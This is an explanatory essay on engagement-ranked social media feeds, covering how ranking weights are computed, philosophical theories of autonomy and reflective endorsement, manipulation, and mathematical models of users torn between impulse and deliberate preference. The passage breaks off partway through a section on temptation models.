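# Engagement-optimised feeds and whether their users would endorse them on reflection

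## How engagement-ranked feeds work and what it means to endorse one

A social media feed is the list of posts that a user scrolls through in an app such as Facebook, Instagram, TikTok or X. Far more posts exist than anyone could read, so a program called a recommender system chooses which to show and in what order. The simplest feed is chronological and shows posts from the accounts the user follows, newest first. Most large platforms use engagement-based ranking instead. Engagement is behaviour that a platform can measure, such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. The platform predicts how much of each behaviour a post will draw from the user, multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results and shows the posts with the highest totals.

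Philosophers use the term "reflective endorsement" for the approval people would give something if they understood it and thought it over. Users would endorse an engagement-ranked feed in this sense if they would approve of both the feed and its effects on them. To find out whether they would, we first need to know where in the ranking system the platform decides what counts as valuable.

### From millions of posts to one screen

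Companies keep most of the details secret, but in *How Platform Recommenders Work* (2022), Thorburn, Bengani and Stray pieced together a common four-stage design from company blog posts, engineers' papers, journalism and leaks.

Automated moderation filters first remove posts that fall into forbidden categories and flag doubtful ones to be placed lower later. Candidate generation then cuts the remaining posts, potentially millions, to about 500 that the user might care about. On networks built around following, most candidates come from followed accounts; on others, a smaller version of the main prediction model, which needs less computation, selects them. The ranking stage scores each candidate and sorts them by score. Because scoring treats each post in isolation, the top ten could all concern the same political row, so a re-ranking stage adjusts the order. Instagram's Explore page, for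 instance, penalises successive posts from one author.

Outsiders can follow X's workings more closely than any other platform's because it has published much of its code. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the 2025 release backwards from the finished timeline. About 1,700 candidate posts enter the system, from accounts the user follows and accounts the user doesn't follow. Models score the posts, filters run before and after scoring, and a last step adds advertisements. Bekavac and Mayer also found 13 points where the live system depends on a model, service, list or setting missing from the release, and the parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. Outsiders also can't confirm that X runs the published code. Exact figures for X therefore deserve some caution, though the general structure matches what Thorburn and his co-authors found elsewhere.

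### The score

In the ranking stage, machine-learning models trained on past behaviour estimate the probability of each kind of engagement, and a formula then multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, point out that the probabilities are forecasts, while the weights express the platform's judgement of how much each reaction is worth. In X's 2023 code, a predicted reply had a weight of 13.5, a retweet 1.0 and a like 0.5. The weights X published in August 2026 put the reply at 5.0, a revision of the company's valuation that did not require any change in users' behaviour.

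Platforms do this often, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* Some weights are negative, such as those for asking to see fewer posts of a certain kind. Some platforms set separate weights for each user, and some use software to find the weights that most increase a single target, such as retention (whether users keep coming back).

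Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, quotes a simplified formula from Thorburn and colleagues:

Value = 1 × Pr(like) + 3 × Pr(comment) + 10 × Pr(share) + 4 × (expected dwell time) − 6 × Pr(fake account) − 7 × Pr(low-quality news) − 10 × Pr(clickbait)

Pr(like) is the probability that this user will like this post if it appears in the feed, and dwell time is how long the user will spend looking at it. The weights are illustrative. The three subtracted terms estimate what kind of thing the post is rather than predict the user's behaviour. Including them is realistic, as Thorburn and his co-authors write that "no real platform optimizes solely for engagement". Jonathan Stray, one of those co-authors, told Hendrix (2024), in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, that nobody had ranked by engagement alone since about 2014 or 2015. When Facebook removed its quality terms in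 a 2019 experiment, people used the platform less. Ravi Iyer, who worked at Facebook's parent company Meta, added in the same conversation that engagement terms still dominate.

JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post that walks through the code, explains that such weights multiply the chance that a particular viewer will react in a given way, not the number of reactions a post has already had. The claim that went round after X's August 2026 release, that one report (weight −234) cancels 468 likes (weight 0.5), is therefore mistaken. The chance that a viewer will report a post is normally tiny. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a report subtracts 0.234 points, about as much as a 47 per cent chance of a like adds.

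### Three posts, ranked twice

Suppose three posts reach the scoring stage for one user: a friend's holiday photos, an angry political clip and a guide to tenants' rights. The classifiers find nothing wrong with any of them, so the subtracted terms are zero. Dwell time is in minutes.

| Post | Pr(like) | Pr(comment) | Pr(share) | Viewing time (minutes) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's photographs | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.10 |
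| Angry political clip | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.5 | 3.50 |
| Guide to tenants' rights | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.4 | 2.14 |

The clip scores 0.10 for likes, 0.60 for comments, 0.80 for shares and 2.00 for viewing time, a total of 3.50. It ranks first although it is the post this user is least likely to "like". More than half of its score comes from viewing time, which only requires the user not to scroll on. Li and Gao use the term "engagement fungibility" for this property of weighted sums, in which a strong forecast for one reaction makes up for a weak forecast for another at a fixed rate. The quality terms can change the ranking. If a classifier put the clip's chance of being clickbait at 0.2, the penalty would cut its score to 1.50 and the guide would rank first.

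Suppose the platform now adds a term, with a weight of 8, for whether the user would call the post worth their time. Platforms can estimate this by asking some users about individual items, training a model on the answers, and predicting what a user would say about items no survey covered, as Stray described the method to Hendrix. They use the same technique to predict clicks.

| Post | Engagement score | Pr("worth my time") | Added points | New score |
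|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's photographs | 1.10 | 0.60 | 4.80 | 5.90 |
| Angry political clip | 3.50 | 0.15 | 1.20 | 4.70 |
| Guide to tenants' rights | 2.14 | 0.70 | 5.60 | 7.74 |

The guide now comes first and the clip last, although the user and every engagement forecast are unchanged. This order depends on the size of the new weight. If it were 2 instead of 8, the clip would still lead, with 3.80 points to the guide's 3.54. The guide overtakes the clip at a weight of about 2.5, but the photographs overtake it only at about 5.3. So a company could truthfully say that it ranks posts partly on what users find worthwhile and still show these three in the old order.

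### What a person wants, and what they would endorse

The two rankings rest on different evidence about what the user wants. Stafford, in *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, mentions people who say they would pay more for healthy food but order the cheap burger at every meal. The burger is their revealed preference, which an observer infers from what they do. The healthy meal is their stated preference, which they give when asked, with or without much thought. Their reflective preference is what they would want after considering their goals, their values and the relevant facts, including what each meal costs, how it affects their health and how much they enjoy it. This might match either of the others. Some people would conclude that they should eat better, and some that the burger is a reasonable pleasure and they had only said they wanted healthy food to make a good impression.

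Engagement-based ranking relies on revealed preference, inferring what users want from what they do, but their behaviour is often hard to interpret. Brown imagines a user who skips one video and watches the next for twelve seconds. The user may enjoy such videos. Or the video may have been merely eye-catching, and the user may have no preference between the two, wish they had watched the one they skipped, or think both a waste of time and want something else. They may also have hate-watched it, or stopped scrolling because their spouse was talking to them. The platform records the same twelve seconds in every case. Several of these explanations involve what philosophers call second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires, such as wanting not to want to keep scrolling.

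Asking people removes some of the ambiguity, and their answers can differ from the feed's choices. A Stanford-led study, described in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), found that X's ranking wrongly treats outrage as interest. But people can state a preference without reflecting on it. The "worth my time" term above predicts a tap on a survey, which a user may give in a second or two without knowing why the post appeared. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, describe survey answers as obtained "in a more reflective way" than engagement. That comparison is fair, but answering a survey still falls far short of weighing a feed against one's goals.

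An endorsement test is any procedure meant to measure whether users reflectively endorse a feed or its effects on them. A feed passes if its users would approve of its influence once they knew what it selects and how it affects them, and had weighed this against their goals and values.

Philosophers dispute whether passing this test should settle the matter. Researchers rarely run the full test, so it is important to check what they measure instead. Continued use of a feed is poor evidence that users endorse it. Leaving its settings unchanged is also poor evidence, because few people use platforms' controls at all (Stray put the share at 1 or 2 per cent). It also matters what the user is approving, since someone could be happy with every post in a feed and still regret spending two hours on it.

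### Selection, behaviour and wants

In public arguments about feeds, people often conflate three claims: that the feed shows users different content from what they would otherwise see, that it changes what they do, and that it changes what they want. Each can be true while the others are false, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

To show that a feed selects different content, researchers compare its output with a baseline, a method called an algorithmic audit. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts the same person followed. This comparison separates the effect of the ranking from the user's own choice of whom to follow. Studies without such a control can mislead. Later work on YouTube found that viewers often reached extreme channels through outside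 links and their own subscriptions, though many people had suspected the recommender of drawing them there. Even a good baseline doesn't show which tweets users prefer, and a user may prefer the more emotional posts from the accounts they follow, so the researchers also asked participants about each tweet.

Comparing heavy and light users of a ranked feed can't show how the feed affects behaviour, because the two groups may have differed before they started using it. Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning feeds at random. The groups then differ at the start only by chance, so researchers can attribute to the feed any later gap too large for chance to explain. Twitter's own randomised experiments, which Milli and colleagues cite, found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-based timeline than with the chronological one. This is solid evidence about behaviour,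 but it doesn't show whether people's desires changed, since someone can eat more crisps when the bowl is within reach without liking crisps any more than before.

The claim that a feed changes what its users want is a claim of preference shift, and testing it means measuring the wants themselves. Users still have to be randomly assigned to feeds, and both groups have to face the same choices or questions at the end, because people shown different posts will click on different things even if their tastes are identical. It also helps to check whether the effect lasts after people stop using the feed. Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) reports research on nearly 5,000 X users in which turning on the algorithmic "For You" feed moved political opinions in a conservative direction, and the effects persisted after users went back to a chronological feed. Such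 persistence is stronger evidence than any count of clicks, but it is evidence about opinions rather than desires, and users who had followed new accounts in the meantime would keep seeing those accounts' posts after switching back.

Whether a feed changes a person's tastes is a separate question from whether they would endorse it on reflection. A person might develop an interest in birdwatching from a feed and be glad of it, or develop no new interests and resent the evenings they spent on it.

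Experiments and audits are more convincing when researchers pre-register them by publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before they have the results. They then cannot quietly drop a failed prediction or promote an outcome that happened to come out well. Milli and colleagues pre-registered five main hypotheses. One was that the engagement-based timeline would leave readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious. Readers instead reported more of all four emotions, and the paper includes this failed prediction alongside the four that held.

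Studies also measure outcomes on different scales, so researchers often convert effects into standard deviations (SD). A standard deviation measures how widely scores typically spread around their average. Tweets in the engagement-based timeline expressed 0.47 SD more anger than those in the chronological one, and 0.24 SD more hostility towards the reader's political opponents. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average tweet in the engagement-based timeline would be angrier than about 68 per cent of chronological tweets and more hostile than about 59 per cent. Both figures would be 50 per cent if the two timelines were equal. The SD here is the spread among the chronological tweets, so the same raw difference in anger would produce a larger number if anger had varied less among those tweets.

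## The philosophical case for judging influence by reflective endorsement

People who are glad that a feed introduced them to birdwatching, or who resent the evenings they spent scrolling, are judging their own wants. Several philosophical theories of autonomy, or self-government, give such judgements special authority. Philosophers developed these theories with addiction, upbringing and moral duty in mind rather than social media, so deriving a standard for feeds from them takes some argument.

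### Desires about desires

In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt compared two drug addicts who both crave the drug and take it. One hates his craving and wants his desire to stop to prevail, while the other is content and would be sorry if the craving faded. They differ in their second-order volitions, Frankfurt's term for wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. The unwilling addict has a will he doesn't want, and in that sense it isn't fully his own. Frankfurt also imagined a "wanton", who has desires but doesn't care which of them prevails.

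Two people who watch videos until one in the morning can leave identical records on the platform even if only one of them stands behind the wish to keep scrolling. This difference has little to do with blame. The moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon separates the question of when someone is responsible for an act from what makes a desire truly that person's own. A user may have only themselves to blame for a late night and still be right to say that they don't stand behind the wish that kept them up.

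*Personal Autonomy* (Vice, 1999) summarises Gerald Dworkin's account of autonomy as having two conditions. Authenticity requires people to identify with their desires and values after critical reflection. Procedural independence requires that nothing has influenced this identification in a way that makes it alien to them. Dworkin set no limits on what an autonomous person may want. Someone could autonomously choose to live under another's orders, and by the same reasoning a user could endorse an evening of celebrity gossip.

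In *The Sources of Normativity*, the text of her 1992 lectures on moral obligation, Korsgaard (2024) gives one reason to rank a person's reflective view above their cravings. People can step back from a desire and ask whether it gives them a reason to act. Feeling the desire again doesn't answer that question. The desire counts as a reason only if they can endorse it under this scrutiny, an outcome Korsgaard calls "reflective success". She borrows a distinction between power and authority from the eighteenth-century philosopher Joseph Butler. Reflection often lacks the power to stop us, but when we act against it we still think we ought to have followed it, and we feel guilt or regret. Someone who decides to put the phone down and then scrolls for another hour has shown that the desire to scroll had more power, but not that it had authority.

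### How a desire came about

On Frankfurt's original account, the origin of a person's desires doesn't matter as long as they fit together now. John Christman, an American political philosopher, thought that it did matter, and in 1991 he proposed a historical test, which Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes in full. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if they meet three conditions:

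1. They paid attention to how the desire was developing and did not resist, or would not have resisted if they had paid attention.
2. Their lack of resistance did not depend on anything that inhibits self-reflection.
3. Their reflection was at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

Suppose a man has come, over a year, to want angry political clips every morning, and someone shows him how it happened. He lingered on a few clips, the ranking model raised its forecast of his viewing time, more clips arrived, and mornings without them began to feel flat. By Christman's test, the desire is his own if he would not have minded any stage of this process, but not if he would have tried to stop it in the second month, however much he enjoys the clips today.

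Finding out where a want came from can also strengthen it. Korsgaard traces this idea to David Hume, who argued that morality grows out of sympathy and that people who learn this will value morality more. Hume accepted that the truth might instead have undermined morality, and that society would then have had to suppress it. The same test applies to feeds. An interest in birds would probably survive a full account of how a feed's ranking encouraged it. If users approve of a feed only because they don't know how it works, they don't reflectively endorse it.

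In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman later restated the test in terms of alienation. A person is alienated from a desire if she experiences it as an outside force and wants to be rid of it. He imagines a revolutionary who discovers that she is devoted to her cause only because someone once kidnapped and tortured her, a memory she had suppressed. If this discovery would make her disavow the cause, her autonomy is in doubt even before she learns the truth. The capacity to reflect isn't enough for autonomy, because she might never use it. A person must also be able to change, since an unwilling addict may understand his addiction perfectly and still be unable to quit.

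Christman's test is fairly easy to pass, because it doesn't require wholehearted approval. A user who says "it's a silly habit and I don't mind it" isn't alienated from the habit and so passes, but would fail a test that required them to be glad of it. Two studies could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same users just by using different tests.

People can approve of a desire without approving of how it came about. In *Defending Historical Autonomy*, Christman (1993) points out that he might love being able to play the piano but hate the methods of the teacher who taught him. A user might likewise value the political education they got from a feed but object to the tricks that kept them reading.

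All these theories concern whether a desire belongs to the person who has it. To criticise a platform on this basis, we need a further premise, that it is wrong to shape people's desires in ways they would disown. This is too strong as a general rule, because a friend whose enthusiasm draws you into a hobby you later regret has usually done nothing wrong. The premise is more convincing for a company that profits from changing people's desires, measures their responses in detail and could find out whether they welcome the change.

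### Applying the standard to recommender systems

Brown uses Frankfurt's account to ask whether recommender systems let people be authentic, or true to themselves. He thinks authenticity has several dimensions and examines two. One is volitional alignment, which means acting on desires you endorse. A lawyer lacks it, for example, if she chose her career to please her parents and wishes she had become a painter. She goes to the office every day, so an observer judging by her behaviour would conclude that she wants to be a lawyer. Brown draws on the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in the 1970s that observed choices can't reveal a person's underlying preferences.

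Brown concludes that recommenders frustrate second-order desires "by design", because they learn mainly from clicks, viewing time and similar signals. His argument supports the slightly weaker claim that if a signal carries no information about what users endorse, a system trained on it will match their second-order desires only by luck, though it may well do so for some users. Measurement is needed to establish how often feeds and second-order desires conflict.

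The other dimension is self-understanding, and Brown thinks feeds can help with it. The BBC journalist Ellie House noticed that Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters and that Spotify had offered her a "sapphic" playlist, and she came to realise that she was bisexual. The philosopher Casey Doyle has objected that people who rely on algorithms to learn about their own minds stop making up those minds themselves. Brown replies that House did make up her own mind, because the recommendations raised a question that she then answered herself.

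Brown worries more about people who misread their feeds. In one of his examples Farah, a progressive Muslim, sees many posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative and limits contact with her relatives. But the system may have chosen the posts because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with a large Muslim population, so she may have distanced herself from her family by mistake. Brown therefore wants recommenders to show users in what respect they are being treated as similar to others.

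House's story also complicates the standard. If a feed helps people discover or form their second-order desires, those desires can't be a fixed basis for judging it. A system that gave House only the music she asked for would probably never have prompted her question. As a compromise, Brown proposes a system that tells users what it has detected and asks whether they want more of it.

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, reach a similar position from computer science. Other researchers had proposed systems that avoid changing users' preferences, or that are penalised for changing them in unnatural ways. Ashton and Franklin object that people welcome some changes, including ones a recommender causes. Evidence about causes can show that a feed made someone like opera, but not whether the person is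 pleased about it. To find that out, the system has to learn their meta-preferences, which are preferences about their preferences. Someone with a guilty pleasure, for example, may enjoy a film but wish they didn't, and someone who dislikes exercise may also dislike that about themselves.

Meta-preferences can also concern the future. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, because he feels he is missing out on a cuisine. A recommender that served him only what he enjoys today would never change his taste, so it would fail him without manipulating him. People also have preferences about how their tastes change. Most are happy for them to change as they learn or practise something, but much less happy for someone else to change them without permission.

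Ashton and Franklin suggest that a system could predict how a recommendation would change a user and ask permission before showing it, much as film classifications warn viewers about what they will see. It could also report what it has inferred about the user, such as a taste for 1970s musicals, and let the user correct it. They don't build or test such a system. The consent step would require accurately predicting how a particular post would change a particular person, which is far harder than predicting a click.

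Related aims appear in *Claude's Constitution*, which the AI company Anthropic issued in 2026 to guide its model Claude. Askell and Carlsmith tie helpfulness to care for people's "deep interests and intentions" and distinguish it from pleasing the user.

### The case for trusting choices

Economists have long relied on revealed preference, which Ashton and Franklin trace to Paul Samuelson's work in 1938, and there are good reasons to do so. A person who opens an app every evening gives up whatever else they might have done, while a person who tells a researcher that they would prefer documentaries gives up nothing and makes a good impression. People also choose with knowledge that they may lack when reflecting later, such as how tired they are after work and how dull the documentary would be. And a thousand views are less ambiguous than a single twelve-second view. A spouse's interruption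 might explain one long pause on a cookery video, but not the same pause every night for a year.

On this view, people don't need to justify idle amusement, and half an hour of dog videos seems no different from gossiping or looking out of a train window. Asking people to consider their goals and values may even bias their answers against such videos, because the question makes them think of things like learning Spanish or calling their mother, and rarely of amusement.

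The rival view also includes a charge of snobbery. Christman, who wants to keep a role for reflection, sets out at length the criticism that theories of autonomy can favour some personality types and social positions over others, and treat habitual self-examination as everyone's ideal. Reflection can also hurt people. If a woman tells her husband that she has been reconsidering their marriage and has decided to stay, he may still be badly shaken. And reflection can be less accurate than behaviour. In Thomas Hardy's novel *Jude the Obscure*, Jude tells himself that he feels only friendly concern for his cousin Sue, but his jealousy and cold sweats are better evidence of what he wants.

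Much of this counts against a crude form of the standard. The standard concerns only what people would approve of if they reflected, so nobody has to stop watching dog videos to assess the habit. Dworkin's version doesn't rank improving pastimes above silly ones, and Christman's requires only that people wouldn't reject the habit. Jude reflects badly because of his strict religious upbringing, and a more honest reflection would have taken his jealousy into account. His case is a reason to treat behaviour as evidence in an endorsement test, but it doesn't show that behaviour should decide the result.

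Choices are also weaker evidence than the rival view needs. More data removes accidents such as the interrupting spouse, but a contented user and an ashamed one can produce the same record for years. People can choose only from the options a platform gives them, and leaving may mean losing touch with friends. The rival view is most persuasive about the burden of proof. When people use a feed steadily, could easily switch to something else and have no complaint, an outsider needs strong evidence to claim that they would object on reflection. Christman makes a similar argument about politics, that we should treat people as the representatives of their own values even though their self-knowledge is patchy.

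### Influence that is wrong whatever the user thinks

Some philosophers judge influence by its method rather than by whether users would endorse it on reflection. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits people's vulnerabilities to steer them towards the manipulator's ends. They cite a leaked Facebook strategy document, according to which the company could tell from young people's activity when they felt "stressed", "anxious" or "useless". An advertiser could then reach them when they were most insecure. Claire Benn and Seth Lazar don't require manipulation to be hidden, and Ashton and Franklin agree with them, since people can know exactly how an influence works and still fall for it.

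This approach and reflective endorsement can give different verdicts on the same case. For example, a girl might see an advertisement for running shoes because software has detected that she feels bad about her body. She buys them, takes up running and at thirty is delighted that she did, even after learning why she saw the advertisement. She endorses both the desire and its history, but the advertiser still exploited an unhappy child. Conversely, an app's makers might explain its ranking clearly and target no particular weakness, yet the app might still absorb so many evenings that most users regret installing it. The app would then fail on reflective endorsement, although its makers hid nothing and perhaps exploited nobody.

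Judging the method is more practical, because a regulator can examine what a company knew and did without guessing what users would think in ideal conditions. But it is hard to say what counts as exploiting a vulnerability. A bakery that lets the smell of bread drift into the street makes use of hunger, and few people would call that manipulation. One natural way to draw the line is to ask which of their weaknesses people would object to others using, but that again relies on reflective endorsement. It seems best to keep both standards, using endorsement to judge what a feed does to its users and exploitation to judge how the company treats them.

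### Four objections

A feed might produce both a desire and the user's approval of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) describes this as a general problem for theories like Frankfurt's, since a brainwasher could implant the endorsement of a motive as easily as the motive itself. Hyun's *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity* (1999) concludes that higher-order desires can never guarantee autonomy, because indoctrination may have produced them too. A feed could have a similar effect without brainwashing, by surrounding a user with people who are proud of being online all day. Ashton and Franklin admit that a recommender could change people's meta-preferences and then satisfy the new ones.

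Dworkin and Christman reply that approval doesn't count if it arose in the wrong way. But it's hard to say which influences corrupt a person's reasoning without already knowing what it is for people to reason for themselves. Korsgaard describes a more modest answer from the eighteenth-century philosopher Francis Hutcheson. We can't step outside all our ways of judging, but we can use one to examine another. A user can judge the wish to scroll from the point of view of their work, friendships or sleep, which the feed may have influenced less. We have some reason to expect these wider concerns to be more stable. Ashton and Franklin, citing the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, note that a nearby burger restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy. Hutcheson's answer weakens as the feed influences more of a person's life, and it would fail for someone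 whose work, friends and opinions all came through the feed.

People also learn to approve of what they have, even when nobody is steering them. Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, named *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. He used the term "adaptive preferences" for wants that shrink to fit the available options without the person noticing. A teenager who has only used engagement-ranked feeds may call them fine for lack of anything to compare them with. Christman's test could easily miss this, since the teenager feels no alienation.

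Elster didn't regard every adjustment as suspect, since people sometimes deliberately train themselves to want what they can have, and they also learn from experience. He suggested that reversibility can help to distinguish these cases from adaptation. If a preference flips when the missing option appears and flips back when it goes, it was probably an adaptation. Researchers can therefore let people live with a different feed for a while before asking which they prefer. This addresses adaptation to the existing feed, but only relative to alternatives that somebody has built, and trying a new feed without one's friends on it is a poor test of what it would be like if everybody used it.

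The next objection is that reflection has no natural stopping point. If a desire needs the approval of a second-order desire, the second-order desire seems to need the approval of a third-order one, and so on. Frankfurt first said that a person ends the series by committing decisively to one desire. According to Peeters's *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, the philosopher Gary Watson replied in 1975 that this is arbitrary because it merely forbids further questions, and Frankfurt later conceded that his idea of decisive commitment was "terribly obscure".

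Korsgaard illustrates the problem with a lawyer who finds a dead client's second will, which takes his money away from medical research and leaves it to a nephew who will spend it on beer and comic books. She could destroy it and nobody would know. The thought disgusts her, but she believes that her disgust exists only because such acts usually do harm, and this one would do good. So she decides to disregard the feeling and do whatever is most useful. Then she can ask why usefulness should move her either. Her decision to disregard her disgust is relevant to feeds because it shows that feeling guilty about something isn't the same as rejecting it on reflection. Someone who feels guilty about watching dog videos may conclude on reflection that they picked up the guilt from their parents and can ignore it.

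Korsgaard holds that people end the questioning by appealing to a practical identity, a description under which they value themselves, such as parent, believer or friend. She grants that her argument up to that point doesn't settle which identity a person should adopt. A woman may endorse a fast, quarrelsome feed as a journalist and reject it as a parent. Judging feeds doesn't require a final foundation, though. Researchers can ask people to reconsider after more time, more information or a conversation with someone who disagrees. Once further thought stops changing a person's answer, it is as stable as we expect any considered opinion to be. Someone whose answer keeps changing has no settled view of the feed.

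Finally, a person's earlier and later selves can disagree. A woman who installs an app may want to use it for twenty minutes a day, and three years later she may think that limit was too strict. She set the limit before she had tried the app, but using the app may have shaped her later view. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry points out that people can govern themselves well while abandoning their plans and even the values behind them, so the earlier plan doesn't deserve priority just because keeping to it looks like self-control. Some experiences, which the philosopher L. A. Paul calls transformative, change people's deeper values so much that they could not have judged the result beforehand.

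The best reply uses Ashton and Franklin's preferences about the process of change. A student who enrols on a music course can agree to be changed by teachers and practice without knowing what she will enjoy at the end of it. A user could similarly agree at the outset to a feed that introduces new subjects and refuse one that learns which posts she can't resist. The case for endorsement is strong when she approved of the process beforehand and approves of the outcome afterwards. When these judgements conflict, none of these theories has a convincing rule for choosing between them, and a researcher would do better to report both than to average them.

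### What an endorsement test has to settle

To measure reflective endorsement, researchers have to decide who judges. Under the theories above, each user judges their own feed, so if 70 per cent approve, the feeds of the other 30 per cent still fail the test. Young children may not be able to judge for themselves at all, and a parent's verdict is not the child's own.

The timing of the question matters because people may give one answer while watching, another the next morning and a third after a month away. Asking before and after a period of use would also show where a person's earlier and later judgements differ.

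Users judging a feed need to know, at a minimum, what its ranking selects, how much time they spend on it and what is known about its effects. Whoever supplies these facts risks persuading users rather than informing them, for example if a researcher lists only harms or a platform lists only benefits.

Approval also depends on the alternative. A user may prefer an engagement-based feed to a chronological one, prefer a feed of friends' posts to both, and wish above all that nobody they knew used the app. A researcher who asks about only one of these comparisons will learn only part of what the user prefers.

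Finally, researchers must decide how far to free users' judgement from the feed's influence. They cannot make it completely independent, but they can ask their questions outside the app, after people have spent time away from it and tried something else. Even then, as Christman admits of his own theory, what a person would think under better conditions can depend on accidents, such as their mood or the wording of a question, so researchers need to vary the wording and ask more than once.

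## Mathematical models of users with conflicting or changing preferences

Computer scientists and economists have built mathematical models of divided and manipulated agents like those philosophers describe, and use them to calculate what happens to a user when a platform maximises engagement. The results apply to real people only as far as the models' assumptions do. In some models the user's preferences conflict but stay fixed, while in others the feed can change them.

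### A user who can't stop

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) think platforms make a mistake by relying on revealed preference, which means inferring what users want from what they do. They compare this to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps because a guest has eaten nearly all of them. The guest may love crisps, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away. Their model assumes that the platform wants only to make its users happy, so any harm comes from misreading their behaviour.

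The user in the model has two decision-making systems. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. System 2 is deliberate, looks ahead and decides whether to open the app at all. Four quantities determine what happens:

- Moreishness (p) is the probability that an item hooks system 1, so that the user moves on to the next item without thinking.
- Span (q) is the probability, after each item, that system 2 is still interested in more.
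- Value (v) is the average worth of an item to system 2 while its interest lasts.
- The outside option (W) is what the user would have gained by spending the same time elsewhere.

After each item, system 1 acts first. With probability p it carries the user on to the next item, whatever system 2 wants. Otherwise system 2 decides, and it leaves if it has had enough. A session therefore has two phases. While system 2 is interested, which lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average, each item brings a net gain of v − W. After that the user gains nothing and loses W per item, but stays for as long as system 1 keeps getting hooked, which is p/(1 − p) more items on average. Adding the two phases gives:

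Average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Average net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net value would be negative, system 2 foresees this and the user stays away, so both figures are zero.

Suppose an item is worth 2 to system 2, the outside option is worth 1, and q is 0.9. The platform now makes the feed more compulsive and changes nothing else.

| Moreishness (p) | Items system 2 wanted | Items it did not want | Session length | Net value |
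|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.92 | User stays away | User stays away | 0 | 0 |

Sessions almost double in length while the user's own valuation falls by nine-tenths. A company that judged its feed by session length would count every change as an improvement until the last one, when the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues call this going "cold turkey", and they prove more generally that whenever only moreishness varies, the setting that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with a net value of exactly zero.

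The company could also have lengthened sessions by holding system 2's interest for longer. With p at 0 and q at about 0.947, sessions again average 19 items, but the net value is 19 instead of 1. More detailed records of session length may not help to tell such cases apart. A feed with p = 0.9 and q = 0.5 produces the same distribution of session lengths as one with p = 0.5 and q = 0.9, provided the items are good enough for the user to keep opening the app. Sessions average 11 items in both feeds, but the user wanted two of them in the first feed and ten in the second.

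At p = 0.9 the user still gets a small net benefit, so they open the app willingly and would truthfully say they would rather have it than not. They would also much prefer the feed in the top row.

Moreishness isn't always harmful, because whatever makes a post hard to leave may also make it better. Suppose value rises with moreishness, so that v = 2 + p. With the other numbers unchanged, net value rises from 10 to a peak of about 14.7 at p = 0.68. It then falls to zero at about p = 0.95, when sessions average between 29 and 30 items. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging feed can differ from the most valuable one in only two ways. Either it is more moreish, or it holds people's interest for longer with items of lower value, such as a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have been enough. If no item is very moreish and all are about equally valuable,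 maximising engagement serves users nearly as well as possible.

A platform can't observe p or q directly, but it can use surveys to estimate them roughly. If users' satisfaction rises with session length at first and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish. The model also predicts when break reminders will help. Suppose every tenth item is a reminder that has no value and doesn't tempt the user to keep scrolling, but doesn't change system 2's interest either. In the feed with p = 0.9, sessions shorten from 19 items to about 14, and net value rises from 1 to about 3.7. In the feed with p = 0, the reminders only waste the user's time, and net value falls from 10 to 8.

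All these conclusions depend on treating system 2's valuation as what the user really wants. That valuation resembles a reflective preference, but it is a modelling assumption, not a finding from asking users. Someone who defends an evening of dog videos could object that the model gives no weight to system 1's enjoyment of the twelfth video. The model also assumes that users know how their sessions usually turn out. Real users who underestimate how long they will stay might keep opening an app with negative net value, so the option of going cold turkey would not protect them.

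### Choosing the tempting item

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, apply a similar idea to which item people choose rather than how long they stay. Each item has an "enrichment", which is the value the user gets from consuming it, and a "temptation", which is its immediate appeal. The user picks the option with the highest choice score:

Choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

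Here λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the user gives to enrichment. The user can always choose something outside the platform. One of the three researchers ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* as their first Netflix DVD, returned it unwatched four months later, and eventually saw it on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do.

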